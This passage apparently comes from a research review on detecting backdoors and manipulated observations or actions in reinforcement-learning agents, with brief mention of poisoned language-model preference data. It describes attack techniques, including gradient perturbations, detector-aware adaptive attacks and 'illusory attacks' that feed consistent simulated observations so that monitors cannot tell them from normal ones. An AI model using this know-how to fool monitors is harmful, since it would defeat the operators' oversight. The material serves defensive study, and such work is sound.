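A search for a backdoor doesn't always have to find the exact trigger. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that in PoisonBench, a set of tests with poisoned preference data, language models often responded to variations of the trigger that they had never seen in training. This makes a backdoor harder to find by searching the data for one fixed word, but it gives anyone testing the finished model more inputs that could reveal it.

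### Watching each step

If a search finds nothing, the operator can still monitor the agent while it works and try to stop it once a trigger has taken effect. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, do this by comparing the probabilities that the agent gives to its possible actions with those in clean runs. At each step they calculate

drift = ½ · sum over actions of [(probability now − clean average) / clean standard deviation]².

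If the robot normally gives "let go" a probability of 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and now gives it 0.07, that action alone adds 12.5 to the drift. A typical deviation of one standard deviation adds 0.5. The detector combines the average drift over a run and the share of unusual steps into a score, and raises an alarm if the score is higher than in 95% of clean runs.

On four Atari games, BehaviorGuard's *AUROC* was above 0.90. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Preparation and 1,000 monitored episodes took 35 minutes, compared with almost seven hours for SHINE, an earlier method that reconstructs the trigger and retrains the agent. SHINE also recovered less of the agent's performance when the attacker had kept the rewards within normal limits during training,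 because it relies on unusual rewards. BehaviorGuard needs the action probabilities and a baseline from clean runs, and the operator may have to renew the baseline when the agent or its opponents change. Yu and colleagues haven't tested it against an attacker who tries to keep the drift low.

Guo and Huang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, use only the states and the actions taken, so their method also works on agents that don't reveal probabilities. The operator first runs the suspect agent for 20,000 episodes in an environment known to contain no triggers. A *Gaussian process* then learns to predict the final reward of an episode from its steps. This kind of statistical model also gives a variance for each prediction, which is low for steps that resemble the recorded ones and high for unfamiliar ones. In the simplest case, with one recorded step,

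variance = 1 − k² / (1 + σ²),

where k is the similarity between the new step and the recorded one, from 0 to 1, and σ² is the noise in the reward. With σ² = 0.01, a similarity of 0.95 gives a variance of 0.11, and a similarity of 0.1 gives 0.99.

The model needs whole episodes, but an operator who wants to stop the robot can't wait for the episode to end. PolicyGuard therefore joins the steps so far to the endings of many recorded episodes, calculates the variance of the current step in each combination, and averages the middle half of the results. A high average suggests that a trigger is active.

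Guo and Huang compared the method with earlier defences on three Atari games and four two-player games. The trigger was a small patch in the image in the Atari games and a series of moves by the opponent in the two-player games. In some tests, the agent had learned the backdoor during training. In others, the researchers attached a separate harmful policy to the agent, and a simple rule switched to it when the trigger appeared. The table gives average AUROC.

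| Method | What it reads | Patch, learned | Patch, attached | Moves, learned | Moves, attached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STRIP | Action probabilities | 0.900 | 0.482 | – | – |
| SCALE-UP | States and actions | 0.841 | 0.476 | – | – |
| PolicyCleanse | States and actions | – | – | 0.718 | 0.503 |
| SHINE | Complete episodes | 0.819 | 0.826 | 0.796 | 0.810 |
| PolicyGuard | States and actions so far | 0.856 | 0.868 | 0.859 | 0.878 |

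STRIP, a method from image classification, did best on learned patch triggers but was no better than guessing when the backdoor was a separate policy. PolicyGuard worked about equally well in both cases because it examines what the agent does rather than how the agent's network responds to altered inputs. PolicyGuard's lead over SHINE is less certain, because Chen and colleagues could not reproduce SHINE's published results on Atari games, even with the official code and help from SHINE's first author.

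The tests of PolicyGuard used equal numbers of backdoored and normal steps, which makes it look more useful than it would be in real use. Against a more recent attack in the game Pong, it caught 75% of backdoored steps and falsely flagged 10% of normal ones, or about 20 false alarms in a clean episode of 200 steps. If a trigger were active on one step in a thousand, fewer than 1% of the alarms would be real. The operator could wait for several flagged steps in a row, as BehaviorGuard does before it overrides an action, but neighbouring steps are similar, so false alarms may also occur in a row.

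PolicyGuard's need for clean experience may be the greater obstacle for a physical robot. At one minute per episode, collecting 20,000 episodes would take two weeks without a break. If the supposedly clean building contained the yellow sticker, the model would learn that dropping objects there is normal. Detection also became much less reliable when Guo and Huang added strong random noise to the states, so a worn camera could weaken detection.

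In two of the two-player games, Guo and Huang also tested an attacker who knew the method and tried to make the backdoor's actions look normal. The backdoor didn't work when the attacker poisoned up to 40% of the training data. With more poisoned data it worked, but the agent played noticeably worse without the trigger, and the variance rose well above normal when the trigger appeared.

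## How are manipulated observations detected?

A planted trigger, such as the 3-by-3-pixel patch that Guo and Huang put in a corner of the screen, works only if someone has poisoned the agent's training. An observation attack can also fool a cleanly trained agent, because a very small change to a neural network's input can change its output. To detect such an attack, an operator can check whether an observation matches a forecast, whether it resembles normal observations, whether it could have followed from the agent's last action, and whether the agent's network responds to it unusually.

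### How a small change to an image changes an action

*Gimitest* (2026), a paper about a tool for testing trained agents, describes the *fast gradient sign method*. Goodfellow and colleagues developed this attack for image classifiers in 2014, and other researchers adapted it to reinforcement learning in 2017. For each pixel, the attacker works out whether making it brighter or darker would make the agent's preferred action less likely. The attacker then brightens or darkens each pixel accordingly, by the same small amount, ε.

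Tiny changes to an observation can add up. An agent that plays Atari games often receives four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 brightness values between 0 and 1. Suppose changing any one value by 0.01 shifts the agent's preference between two actions by 0.00005. If every value is changed by that amount and all the changes shift the preference in the same direction, the total shift is 28,224 × 0.00005 ≈ 1.4. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical shift is only √28,224 × 0.00005 ≈ 0.008.

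*Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul and Marchal, 2021) tests agents in Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. Random changes of up to 0.01 per pixel did little harm to the agents, but changes of the same size made with the gradient method lowered one agent's score from 21 to −21. The paper also presents fixed patterns, calculated in advance, that an attacker can add to every frame. Adding one takes about 0.03 milliseconds, so the attacker can keep up with the game.

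### Comparing the observation with a forecast

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, trained a network to predict the current frame from earlier frames and the agent's earlier actions. At each step, the policy computes action probabilities for both the predicted frame and the frame it received. The detector adds up the differences between the two sets of probabilities and raises an alarm if the total is above a threshold.

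Suppose the delivery robot is carrying an object towards the shelf, and the threshold is 0.5.

| Action | Probability from the forecast | Probability from a clean frame | Probability from an altered frame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drive on | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Turn | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Let go | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| Total difference from the forecast | – | 0.10 | 1.40 |

The altered frame sets off the alarm. The robot then uses the probabilities from the forecast, so it will probably drive on instead of dropping the object.

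The detector compares actions, which probably works better than comparing the two images directly. A change of 0.01 per pixel may be smaller than the forecast's errors, so an image comparison could miss it, but the change can harm the agent only by changing an action.

Lin and colleagues tested visual foresight on five Atari games, training the forecasting model on a million frames per game. The attacker altered about half of all frames by at most 0.003 per pixel, and the tests counted only alterations that changed the agent's action. The method compared well with three detectors designed for single images. The paper reports curves of precision against recall rather than a false alarm rate. Detection improved as the forecasts became more accurate, so the method suits predictable settings, such as games and controlled workplaces, better than busy streets.

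The attacker in these tests didn't know about the detector. Lin and colleagues suggested that an attacker who also wanted to mislead the forecast would have to start altering frames earlier, which would make the attack easier to detect. Tekgul and Marchal later built their own version of visual foresight and tested it against their fixed patterns, which appear in every frame. The table gives average scores over ten games, with changes of up to 0.01 per pixel.

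| Attack | Pong, no defence | Pong, visual foresight | Freeway, no defence | Freeway, visual foresight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21 | 21 | 34 | 32 |
| New change for every frame | −21 | 21 | 0 | 32.6 |
| Fixed pattern, from a search for the smallest harmful change | −19.8 | 0.4 | 4 | 25.8 |
| Fixed pattern, from averaged gradients | −21 | −21 | 0.5 | 20.9 |

Visual foresight restored normal play against the older attack but not against the fixed patterns, possibly because the forecast uses earlier frames that contain the same pattern. Tekgul and Marchal note that the results also depend on forecast accuracy and the choice of threshold, so a more accurate forecasting network might have done better.

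### Comparing observations with normal ones

A detector can also learn what normal observations look like. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) uses an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses recent observations and then reconstructs them. Because it is trained only on normal observations, it should reconstruct unusual ones badly. The detector raises an alarm if any reading differs from its reconstruction by more than a threshold.

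Another network, the denoiser, then estimates the true observation and passes it to the policy. Xiong and colleagues trained the denoiser on normal recordings that they altered afterwards, so they did not need to make robots fall to collect training data.

They tested the method on five simulated robots, from a hopping leg with 11 readings to a humanoid with 376. The detector wrongly flagged at most 5% of observations when there was no attack, and it missed fewer than 4% of altered observations. In one test on the hopping robot, it caught nearly every alteration, but the paper's figures imply that about 30% of its alarms were false.

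False alarms do less harm here than in a system that stops the robot, because they only replace a genuine reading with an estimate. With the defence running and no attack, the robots kept 91% to 100% of their usual reward. Protection during attacks varied more. The defence raised one humanoid policy's reward from 585 to 5,130, close to normal, but it raised the reward of one policy on a four-legged robot from −157 to only 1,042, compared with more than 5,500 in normal operation.

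Xiong and colleagues also tested an attacker who had full access to the detector and denoiser. This attacker reduced the defended robots' rewards by up to 28%, but in 23 of 40 tests the reward rose compared with the ordinary attack. An attacker who knows more can always use the ordinary attack, so these rises suggest that the researchers' search did not find the strongest attack. A more skilful attacker might reduce rewards by more than 28%. The paper reports only the change in reward for these tests, so it is unclear how many alterations were detected.

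Tekgul and Marchal's detector checks whether the agent's actions look normal. It learns from 12 clean games how often each action follows another, then measures the KL divergence between those frequencies and the ones in the current game. In Pong, it detected all five attacks they tried, with no false alarms. In Freeway, it made no errors in 12 of 15 combinations of agent and attack, but it missed half the attacks in the worst combination. In Breakout, attacked games often ended before the detector had enough actions to compare.

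This detector is slow because the frequencies are unstable at the start of a game. In most settings it ignores the first 400 steps, which last about 27 seconds at 15 decisions per second. The delivery robot could drop its object long before then. Tekgul and Marchal also concede that an attacker who knew about the detector could evade it by altering fewer frames, though the attack would then do less damage.

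### Checking whether one state can follow another

An observation can look normal and still be impossible at that moment. Majadas, García and Fernández (2024), in *Clustering-based attack detection for adversarial reinforcement learning*, give the example of an agent that moves up one square in a small maze while the attacker reports that the agent has moved two. The agent often visits the reported square, so a detector that checks only positions misses the change, even though no single move leads there from the agent's last position.

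Their detector therefore examines whole transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, the next state and the reward. It works as follows:

1. The operator records about 25,000 transitions without an attack.
2. A standard algorithm called k-means sorts them into up to 1,024 clusters of similar transitions.
3. For each cluster, the detector calculates the average distance of its transitions from the centre.
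4. During use, it flags a new transition that is farther from the nearest centre than this average.

Majadas and colleagues tried four types of attack in a grid world and three simple control tasks: balancing a pole, driving a car up a hill and swinging up a two-part arm. The detector caught between 61% and 100% of attacks and did worst in the car task. Attacks planned to cause long-term damage were often easier to catch there than simple ones, because they led the agent into parts of the task it rarely visited. None of the attackers adapted to the detector.

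The paper doesn't give a false alarm rate alongside these detection rates, and the threshold suggests that it could be very high. Many normal transitions must be farther from the centre than average, including 56% of them if a cluster's transitions are spread evenly over a flat disc. The method stops the agent at the first flagged transition, so in that case the agent would have less than a 2% chance of completing five normal steps.

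The problem is smaller in the grid world, where 1,024 clusters are nearly enough to give each possible transition its own centre. In the other tasks, an operator would need a looser threshold and would catch fewer attacks. Majadas and colleagues tested this trade-off by applying one adjustable threshold to every cluster. With 1,024 clusters, the AUROC was above 0.8 in the grid world and the pole task, but lower for the car and the arm.

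Checking transitions is still useful because it can expose a false observation that any check of single observations would miss, but it can't detect an attacker who invents whole sequences that match the normal statistics.

### Testing how the policy responds nearby

An attacker looking for a harmful image usually searches close to the true one. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, look for a trace of that search in the agent's network. They define the cost of an image as −ln(probability of the agent's preferred action), so the cost is low when the agent is confident.

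The detector calculates how steeply the cost changes around the received image. It then alters the image slightly in a direction that should raise the cost, and calculates

score = actual new cost − new cost predicted from the slope.

Suppose the preferred action has a probability of 0.82, which gives a loss of 0.20. Extrapolating from the slope gives a predicted loss of 0.50 after the alteration, but the actual loss is 0.30, so the score is −0.20. Normal images tend to have clearly negative scores because the loss curves downwards around them. An attacker's image might score −0.02. If scores in clean operation average −0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.03, the attacker's image is six standard deviations above the mean.

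The difference comes from how the attacker found the image. If the cost curved sharply downwards there, a small further change could lower it a lot, so the search would have continued. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen prove a limit on this downward curvature for a search that has reached a local minimum, where no small change lowers the cost further. Real attacks don't always reach a local minimum, so the proof explains the results but doesn't guarantee them.

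In seven Atari games, the detector caught 69% to 100% of altered images from six attack methods, with a false alarm rate of 1%. It caught more than 99% of images from the simple gradient method and the smallest share from attacks that search longer for a smaller change. The false alarm rate applies to each image, so the detector would raise about nine false alarms a minute for an agent that makes 15 decisions per second. An operator would need to wait for several alarms close together or add a second check.

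Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen then let the attacker include the detector's score in the search. Detection fell to between 38% and 85%, depending on the game. The attack had to keep at least 90% of its usual effect, so an attacker who accepted a weaker effect might evade the detector more often.

They also tested their method and an older detector from image classification against an attack known to defeat the older one. The older detector caught fewer than 2% of the altered images, while theirs caught 86% to 99%. Good results against an attacker who knows nothing about the detector, as in the tests of visual foresight and clustering, are therefore weak evidence that the detector will work against an attacker who does.

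Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen point out that the same reasoning could apply to any model that turns a complex input into probabilities, including language models, but they tested it only on games. A detector can't change a word slightly the way it can brighten a pixel, so for text it would have to make the small change in the numbers that represent the word inside the model.

### Recent detectors and benchmarks

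Much of the newer work treats false observations as one case of *out-of-distribution detection*, noticing when an agent's situation differs from those in its training. This work deals mostly with broken sensors and changed surroundings rather than attackers.

*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses only two statistics for each sensor reading over a short window: its average, and how similar the latest value is to the earlier ones. An earlier method calculated 794. An isolation forest, the kind of general-purpose anomaly detector used earlier for unusual rewards, scores each reading, and the detector averages the scores. It needed about 600 times less computing and was about 5 percentage points more accurate on average than strong alternatives.

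*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on nine types of fault in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft with eight sensor readings. Each detector learned from 30 normal flights. The researchers introduced each fault a third of the way through 20 further flights. The table gives the best detector's results for four faults in the observations.

| Fault | What the best detector uses | AUROC | False alarm rate when it catches 95% of faulty steps |
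| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random noise in the readings | Statistics of a recent window | 0.999 | 0% |
| Readings randomly replaced by zero | Statistics of a recent window | 0.998 | 0% |
| Readings shifted to a new range | How common such readings are | 0.997 | 0.6% |
| Readings delayed by up to ten steps | Forecast of the next state | 0.697 | 85% |

The result for noise is weak evidence about attacks, because Mittag and colleagues scaled the noise to each reading's normal variation, while an attacker can choose a much smaller change that does more harm.

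Delay was hard to detect because every delayed reading was genuine and looked normal. Flights had only 334 steps left when the delay began, and the best detector, with a threshold set on clean flights, took an average of 323 steps to raise its alarm. It must therefore have raised no alarm in most flights. A signed time stamp would reveal the delay immediately.

The benchmark also showed how easily the timing of faults can make a detector look better than it is. One detector's scores rose towards the end of every flight, even without a fault. Since the faults also came late, the detector seemed excellent, with an average AUROC of 0.901. When Mittag and colleagues compared faulty steps with clean ones from the same point in a flight, its average AUROC fell to 0.539, barely better than guessing.

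### Blank, frozen and missing observations

An attacker can also black out a camera, repeat an old frame or block observations altogether. A simple rule can detect a frame in which every pixel is zero. If frames are numbered, a gap in the sequence shows that one is missing.

Frozen readings are easy to notice if the sensor is normally noisy. If a distance sensor repeats its previous value 5% of the time and repeats are independent, the chance of four repeats in a row is 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000. But some readings stay the same for good reasons. In LunarLander, two readings show whether the craft's legs are touching the ground, and both should stay at zero until it lands. The operator therefore needs a separate rule for each reading.

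The agent can also use its actions to check its observations. If the delivery robot tries to turn and its camera image doesn't change, either the camera has frozen or the wheels haven't moved, and a sensor on the wheels can show which.

A general-purpose detector may overlook a single frozen sensor. In Aljaafari and colleagues' method, a frozen reading has the highest possible similarity to its earlier values, which should look unusual if the sensor is normally noisy. But the detector averages its scores over all readings, so one frozen reading out of eight gets only an eighth of the weight. Mittag and colleagues' benchmark can't be used to measure how much this matters, because its nine faults include a stuck engine control but not a frozen sensor.

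It is much harder to tell why the observations stopped. A loose cable, a crashed program or a dirty lens can produce the same record as an attack. As with missing event reports, the timing may offer a clue. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, the attacker altered observations only when the agent's predicted future reward was low, for example because the robot was about to fall. Suppose such moments make up 10% of all steps. If the camera freezes five times at random, the probability that every freeze begins at such a moment is 1 in 100,000.

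A fault could still explain the pattern, because a robot shakes its own cables when it stumbles. The operator can check this by shaking the robot while it is switched on but idle. If the camera freezes again, the cable is the more likely cause.

The robot may have to respond before anyone finds the cause. It can act on forecasts for a short time, but each new forecast depends more on earlier forecasts and less on real images. Lin and colleagues trained their network to forecast up to five steps ahead, which is a third of a second at 15 decisions per second. After that, a robot without a second camera should stop, whether the cause is a fault or an attack.

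## Can interference be made impossible to detect?

A detector compares the feedback it receives with a standard for normal feedback. If an attacker can give false feedback exactly the same statistics as genuine feedback, no comparison will reveal it, however long the record. Franzmeyer and colleagues (first version 2022, final version 2024) call this an *illusory attack*. Such attacks are possible, but they depend on conditions that an operator can often remove.

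### How much evidence a test needs

A detector reduces a whole record to one answer, "attack" or "no attack". It can't create evidence that the record didn't contain, so the KL divergence between normal and attacked records limits how good it can be. If f is the false alarm rate and m is the share of attacks that the detector misses, the limit that Franzmeyer and colleagues use is

f · ln(f/(1 − m)) + (1 − f) · ln((1 − f)/m) ≤ D(normal ‖ attacked).

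The left side is itself a KL divergence for a yes/no event, an alarm, which has probability f in normal operation and 1 − m under attack.

If D is zero, the left side must be zero too, so the false-alarm rate f equals the detection rate 1 − m. A detector that raises false alarms in 5% of clean episodes, for example, will catch only 5% of attacks. An operator could do just as well by flagging episodes at random.

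A longer record helps only if D is above zero. For error rates of 5% each, the left side is 0.9 × ln 19 ≈ 2.65 nats. If every episode supplies 0.01 nats and the episodes are independent, their evidence adds up, and the operator needs at least 2.65/0.01 = 265 episodes. A real test may need more. If the trace is a slight shift in the average of a normally distributed reading, even the best test needs about 540. With enough episodes, the operator can still reach these error rates.

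### A one-step example

Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate the idea with a one-step task. The agent starts in state A with probability 1/3 or state B with probability 2/3, observes its state, and chooses an action. The returns in the paper are consistent with a reward of 2 for the right choice in A, 1/2 for the right choice in B, and 0 for a mistake. Without an attack, the agent earns 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1 on average.

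An ordinary attacker reports the opposite state every time. The agent always chooses wrongly and earns 0, but it sees A in two thirds of episodes instead of one third.

A more careful attacker reports B whenever the true state is A, but reports A in only half of the episodes that start in B. Two thirds of the agent's observations are then false, but it still sees A in 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 of episodes, exactly as often as without interference. It chooses correctly only in the third of episodes in which the attacker reports B truthfully, so it earns 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

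Other attackers could accept a small trace in return for more damage. Every attacker in the table lies whenever the state is A, but they differ in how often they lie when it is B.

| Lies in state B | Agent sees A | Average reward | Evidence per episode | Fewest episodes for 5% errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% of the time | 33% | 0.17 | 0 | No number is enough |
| 60% | 40% | 0.13 | 0.0095 nats | 280 |
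| 75% | 50% | 0.08 | 0.057 nats | 47 |
| Always | 67% | 0 | 0.23 nats | 12 |

The undetectable attack does five sixths of the possible damage here because both states are common. If only 1% of episodes started in A, the attacker could falsify at most 2% of observations without changing the frequencies, by reporting every A as B and an equal number of Bs as A.

### Keeping a longer story consistent

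In a longer episode, false observations must also fit one another and the agent's actions. Franzmeyer and colleagues divide the detector's job into three checks, for an agent that normally sees the full state of its environment:

- Every observation must be a possible one.
- It must follow from the last observation and action with its normal probability.
- Older observations must not improve the prediction.

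The third check catches feedback that looks right one step at a time. Suppose the robot sees a lamp that is randomly on or off at each step, and an attacker instead shows it the sequence "on, on, off, off" repeatedly. After "on", the lamp is on half the time and off half the time, as it should be. But anyone who remembers the last two readings can predict the next one with certainty.

A *perfect illusory attack* passes all three checks. In the task CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it, and the pole is equally likely to start leaning slightly to either side. The attacker shows the agent a mirror image of the true starting position, then runs a simulation from that false start, feeding in the agent's actions and showing the agent the result. The agent sees itself balancing the pole well, while the same pushes knock the real pole over. The mirrored start is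 as likely as the true one and the simulation obeys the normal physics, so the observations have the same statistics as they would without an attack.

The method needs randomness. If every episode began in the same state and every action had one fixed result, the only normal observation at each step would be the true one, so the agent could detect any change. Franzmeyer and colleagues prove that some environments allow no perfect illusory attack. The 2022 version of their paper includes a small maze in which the attacker tries to lead the agent into lava. The attacker can do this from one of the two starting squares by showing the agent a consistent series of false positions, but it can't from the other, so there it leaves the observations unchanged.

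### Tests with a learned detector

Franzmeyer and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a relaxed version of the attack, which may leave small traces. It learns to reduce the victim's reward, with a penalty for observations that don't follow from the previous ones. They compared it with an earlier learned attack that limits the size of each change but ignores consistency over time.

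Their detector was a small neural network trained on clean episodes to predict the next observation. It flagged an episode if an observation was too far from the prediction, with the threshold set to give about 3% false alarms. The table gives the share of episodes flagged, followed by the victim's average reward.

| Task | No attack | Earlier attack | Relaxed illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
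| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CartPole | 3.1%; 500 | 99.7%; 9 | 3.7%; 9 | 3.1%; 30 |
| Pendulum | 3.2%; −189 | 97.7%; −1,387 | 4.9%; −1,170 | 3.6%; −1,205 |
| HalfCheetah | 3.1%; 2,595 | 97.1%; −1,644 | 4.7%; −179 | 3.3%; 6 |
| Hopper | 3.4%; 958 | 95.6%; −762 | 3.5%; −158 | 3.2%; 679 |

The detector flagged perfect illusory attacks about as often as clean episodes, as the theory requires. Avoiding detection weakened the attack only a little in CartPole and Pendulum but much more in the other two tasks. In Hopper, a simulated hopping leg, the perfect attack removed less than a third of the reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the leg's foot moves much the same way whatever the agent observes.

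The low detection rates for the relaxed attack are less convincing. Actions in these tasks have fixed results, so a perfect forecast would expose any inconsistent observation at once. The detector's network had only two layers of ten units, and its threshold had to be wide enough to allow for the network's errors, which made the attack easier to miss. It also checked each step separately, so small errors in the same direction never added up to an alarm. A better forecast, or a detector that averages its errors as Bellman Deviation Detection does, might catch many more of these attacks.

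Robust policies gave little protection. With a tighter limit on the size of changes, the relaxed attack scored 55% on the paper's damage scale against ordinary agents and 76% against agents that had trained with an attacker. It still scored 47% against randomised smoothing, which adds noise to observations.

### Human observers

Ten graduate-level students then watched short videos of CartPole and Pendulum and marked those that didn't match an introductory video of the normal system.

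| What the video showed | Share marked as suspicious |
| --- | --- |
| No attack | 34% |
| Relaxed illusory attack | 32% |
| Earlier learned attack | 81% |
| Small changes without learning (CartPole only) | 83% |

The earlier attacks were easy to see because the cart appeared to jump sideways. The students couldn't tell illusory attacks from normal operation, but they weren't very good at recognising normal operation either. The CartPole clips lasted only ten frames. The study collected 120 judgements each of clean and illusory videos, so it could have missed a real difference of about ten percentage points. A trained operator who watches one robot for months might do better.

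### Attacks on the agent's actions

An attacker can also intercept commands on their way from the agent to the machine. The machine then carries out a different action from the one the agent ordered, and the agent sees the true result. Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, studied how much damage such an attacker can do while leaving a given amount of evidence.

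Russo and Proutiere argue that whether an attack is stealthy depends on how the system responds to it. Earlier research treated an attack as stealthy if it changed each action only slightly, but a slight change can lead to a state that the ordered action could never have produced, and a large change can lead to a normal state. Russo and Proutiere measure the evidence of an attack by the *information rate* I, the average KL divergence between the results of the executed action and the expected results of the ordered one. By the classical bound on detection delay, an operator who accepts one false alarm in T steps needs about (ln T)/I steps to notice the attack.

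Suppose the robot fails to turn on 10% of its attempts because its wheels slip, and the operator accepts one false alarm per million attempts. The attacker cancels some of the other turns.

| Failed turns under attack | Evidence per turn | Turns until detection | Extra failures by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.044 nats | About 310 | About 31 |
| 11% | 0.00054 nats | About 25,600 | About 256 |

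Each turn, the weaker attack does a tenth of the damage but leaves only about an eightieth of the evidence, so it does about eight times as much total damage before the operator notices it. An operator who expects a patient attacker therefore has to consider how much damage accumulates before an alarm, as well as how long the alarm takes.

Russo and Proutiere tested the trade-off on a simulated shop that orders stock to meet random demand averaging six items a day. One attacker could change each order by up to three items. Another chose changes at random, with probabilities calculated to leave little evidence. The two attacks reduced the shop's reward by a similar amount, but the second took about three times as long to detect. For linear systems, they also proved that partly random attacks beat attacks that respond to each state in a fixed way.

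The method can also help the defender. For any chosen loss of reward, a linear program finds the attack with the lowest upper limit on the evidence it leaves. The operator can run the program for several policies to see which one makes damaging attacks easiest to notice. A cleverer attacker might leave less evidence than the limit suggests.

An attack with an information rate of zero does no harm in this setting. The agent observes the true states, and its reward depends only on those states and the actions it chose. If the states follow their normal statistics, so do the rewards. False observations are more dangerous because they can hide the states in which the harm occurs.

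If the reward instead depends on the action the machine carries out, the agent can use the reward as further evidence. The information rate then gains a second term, the KL divergence between the reward distributions for the executed and ordered actions. If rewards are not random, a single reward that doesn't match the ordered action can reveal the attack.

### Later work

Russo and Proutiere called for research on making attacks easier to detect. Watermarks in the agent's own actions serve that purpose, but much of the later work has improved the attacks. *Optimal Actuator Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained attackers to interfere with a simulated vehicle at scattered moments. In one scenario, a detector based on prediction errors caught only 13% to 15% of the attacked moments.

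Even a detection rate this low can be useful against repeated attacks. If each attacked moment had an independent 13% chance of being detected, 20 of them would trigger at least one alarm with a probability of about 94%. The operator would learn something from that alarm only if the false alarm rate were much lower than 13%.

*CIVA* (2026), which deals with agents that use a learned model of their surroundings, includes a version of the illusory attack among its comparisons. This version looks for an image that makes the agent choose badly, and penalizes an image more the further it is from a forecast of the true one. Staying close to the forecast is a weaker condition than matching normal statistics, because genuine images differ from the forecast by a certain amount of noise, and a series of images that always stayed unusually close to it would be suspicious too.

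### What each side has to know

The perfect attack on CartPole requires an accurate simulator, a live view of the agent's actions and control over every reading the agent receives. The attacker doesn't need to know the victim's policy, because the simulation responds to whatever the agent does. The relaxed attack does need a victim to train against, and Franzmeyer and colleagues trained it for three million steps. Both attacks used the tasks' own physics engines, so the simulated physics was exactly right.

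A real attacker would have to build the simulator from limited observation, which leads to the learning race that Rani and Franceschetti analysed. If the simulator's mistakes give the defender an average of 0.001 nats of evidence per step, detecting the attack with 5% error rates takes at least 2,650 steps, or about three minutes for a robot that makes 15 decisions per second. To use that evidence, the defender needs an equally good model of normal operation.

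Franzmeyer and colleagues prove that a defender without any such model can't succeed. For every attack on observations, some environment with hidden states and no attacker would give the agent exactly the same experience. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't tell the two apart. The bandit learner whose rewards were false from the first pick had the same problem.

### A signal that the attacker doesn't control

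The guarantee of undetectability covers only the signals the attacker has matched. In CartPole, the perfect attack cut the average episode from 500 steps to 30. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume the victim has no genuine reward signal during use, but an operator who timed how long the real pole stayed up would notice the attack immediately.

Even an imperfect independent signal can be enough to detect interference. Suppose the operator of the one-step task adds a cheap sensor that the attacker can't reach and that identifies the state correctly 90% of the time. In normal operation, the sensor disagrees with the agent's observation in 10% of episodes. Under the attack that was undetectable without the sensor, two thirds of the agent's observations are false, and the sensor disagrees in 63% of episodes. If the operator raises an alarm after at least four disagreements in ten episodes, the false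 alarm rate is 1.3% and the test misses 3.4% of attacks.

Franzmeyer and colleagues call such a signal *reality feedback*, and they tested whether an agent could use it to protect itself. They gave a CartPole agent true readings for either the pole or the cart while the attacker falsified the rest.

| Genuine reading | Reward of an ordinary agent | Reward of an agent trained with an attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
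| Pole | 10 | 182 |
| Cart | 9 | 16 |

Even the best combination recovered only about a third of the normal reward of 500. An agent with no experience of attacks gained almost nothing from the genuine reading, because it had never learned to rely on one reading over another. Readings of the pole were also far more useful than readings of the cart, since the task is to keep the pole upright. An operator who can protect only one sensor should choose the one that shows most directly whether the task is going well.

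The agent may also be able to find a contradiction by looking around. In another maze from the 2022 version, the agent uses two coloured squares as landmarks, and the attacker shifts both by the same amount. The squares stay the same distance apart, but their distances from the walls change. An agent that checked those distances could detect the attack and navigate by the walls instead.

### Can hidden events leave no trace?

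An attacker who only withholds reports can't keep the statistics normal. If a share p of button presses normally produces a report, removing a share s of those reports lowers the rate to p(1 − s). When p is 95%, removing one report in 20 leaves 0.015 nats of evidence per press, so a test with 5% error rates needs at least 173 presses. Removing one in 100 raises this to about 3,100 presses. This assumes the operator knows p from a clean period and knows when the robot pressed the button.

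To restore the normal rate, the attacker has to replace the missing reports with false ones. Suppose the button registers 90% of presses and the link never loses a report, so 100 presses normally produce 90 reports. The attacker could invent reports for the ten failed presses and hide ten genuine ones. The total would still be 90, but the robot would have the wrong information about 20 presses. With a button that registers 99% of presses, the same method could mislead the robot about only two presses in 100. More reliable equipment therefore reduces the harm an attacker can do without being detected.

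The attacker would also have to hide what happens after an invented report. The robot drives to the cabinet and finds it locked, which should never happen after a successful press, so the attacker must also falsify the camera images and then the results of whatever the robot does next.

Message authentication stops an attacker from inventing reports, but on a lossy link the attacker may still be able to choose some of the reports that go missing. If the link normally loses 5% of reports, an attacker with a better receiver could pick up some of the reports that would have been lost, pass them on, and hide the same number of others. The loss rate would stay at 5%, and the recovered reports would have valid tags because they are genuine.

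Even where interference leaves a trace, evidence accumulates only while the attacker keeps interfering. In Nodari's Keys World, a single missing report may have been enough to ruin an episode. If an attacker hides one report on a lossy link and then stops, the operator has little chance of noticing unless accidental loss is very rare, as it is with acknowledgements and repeated sending.
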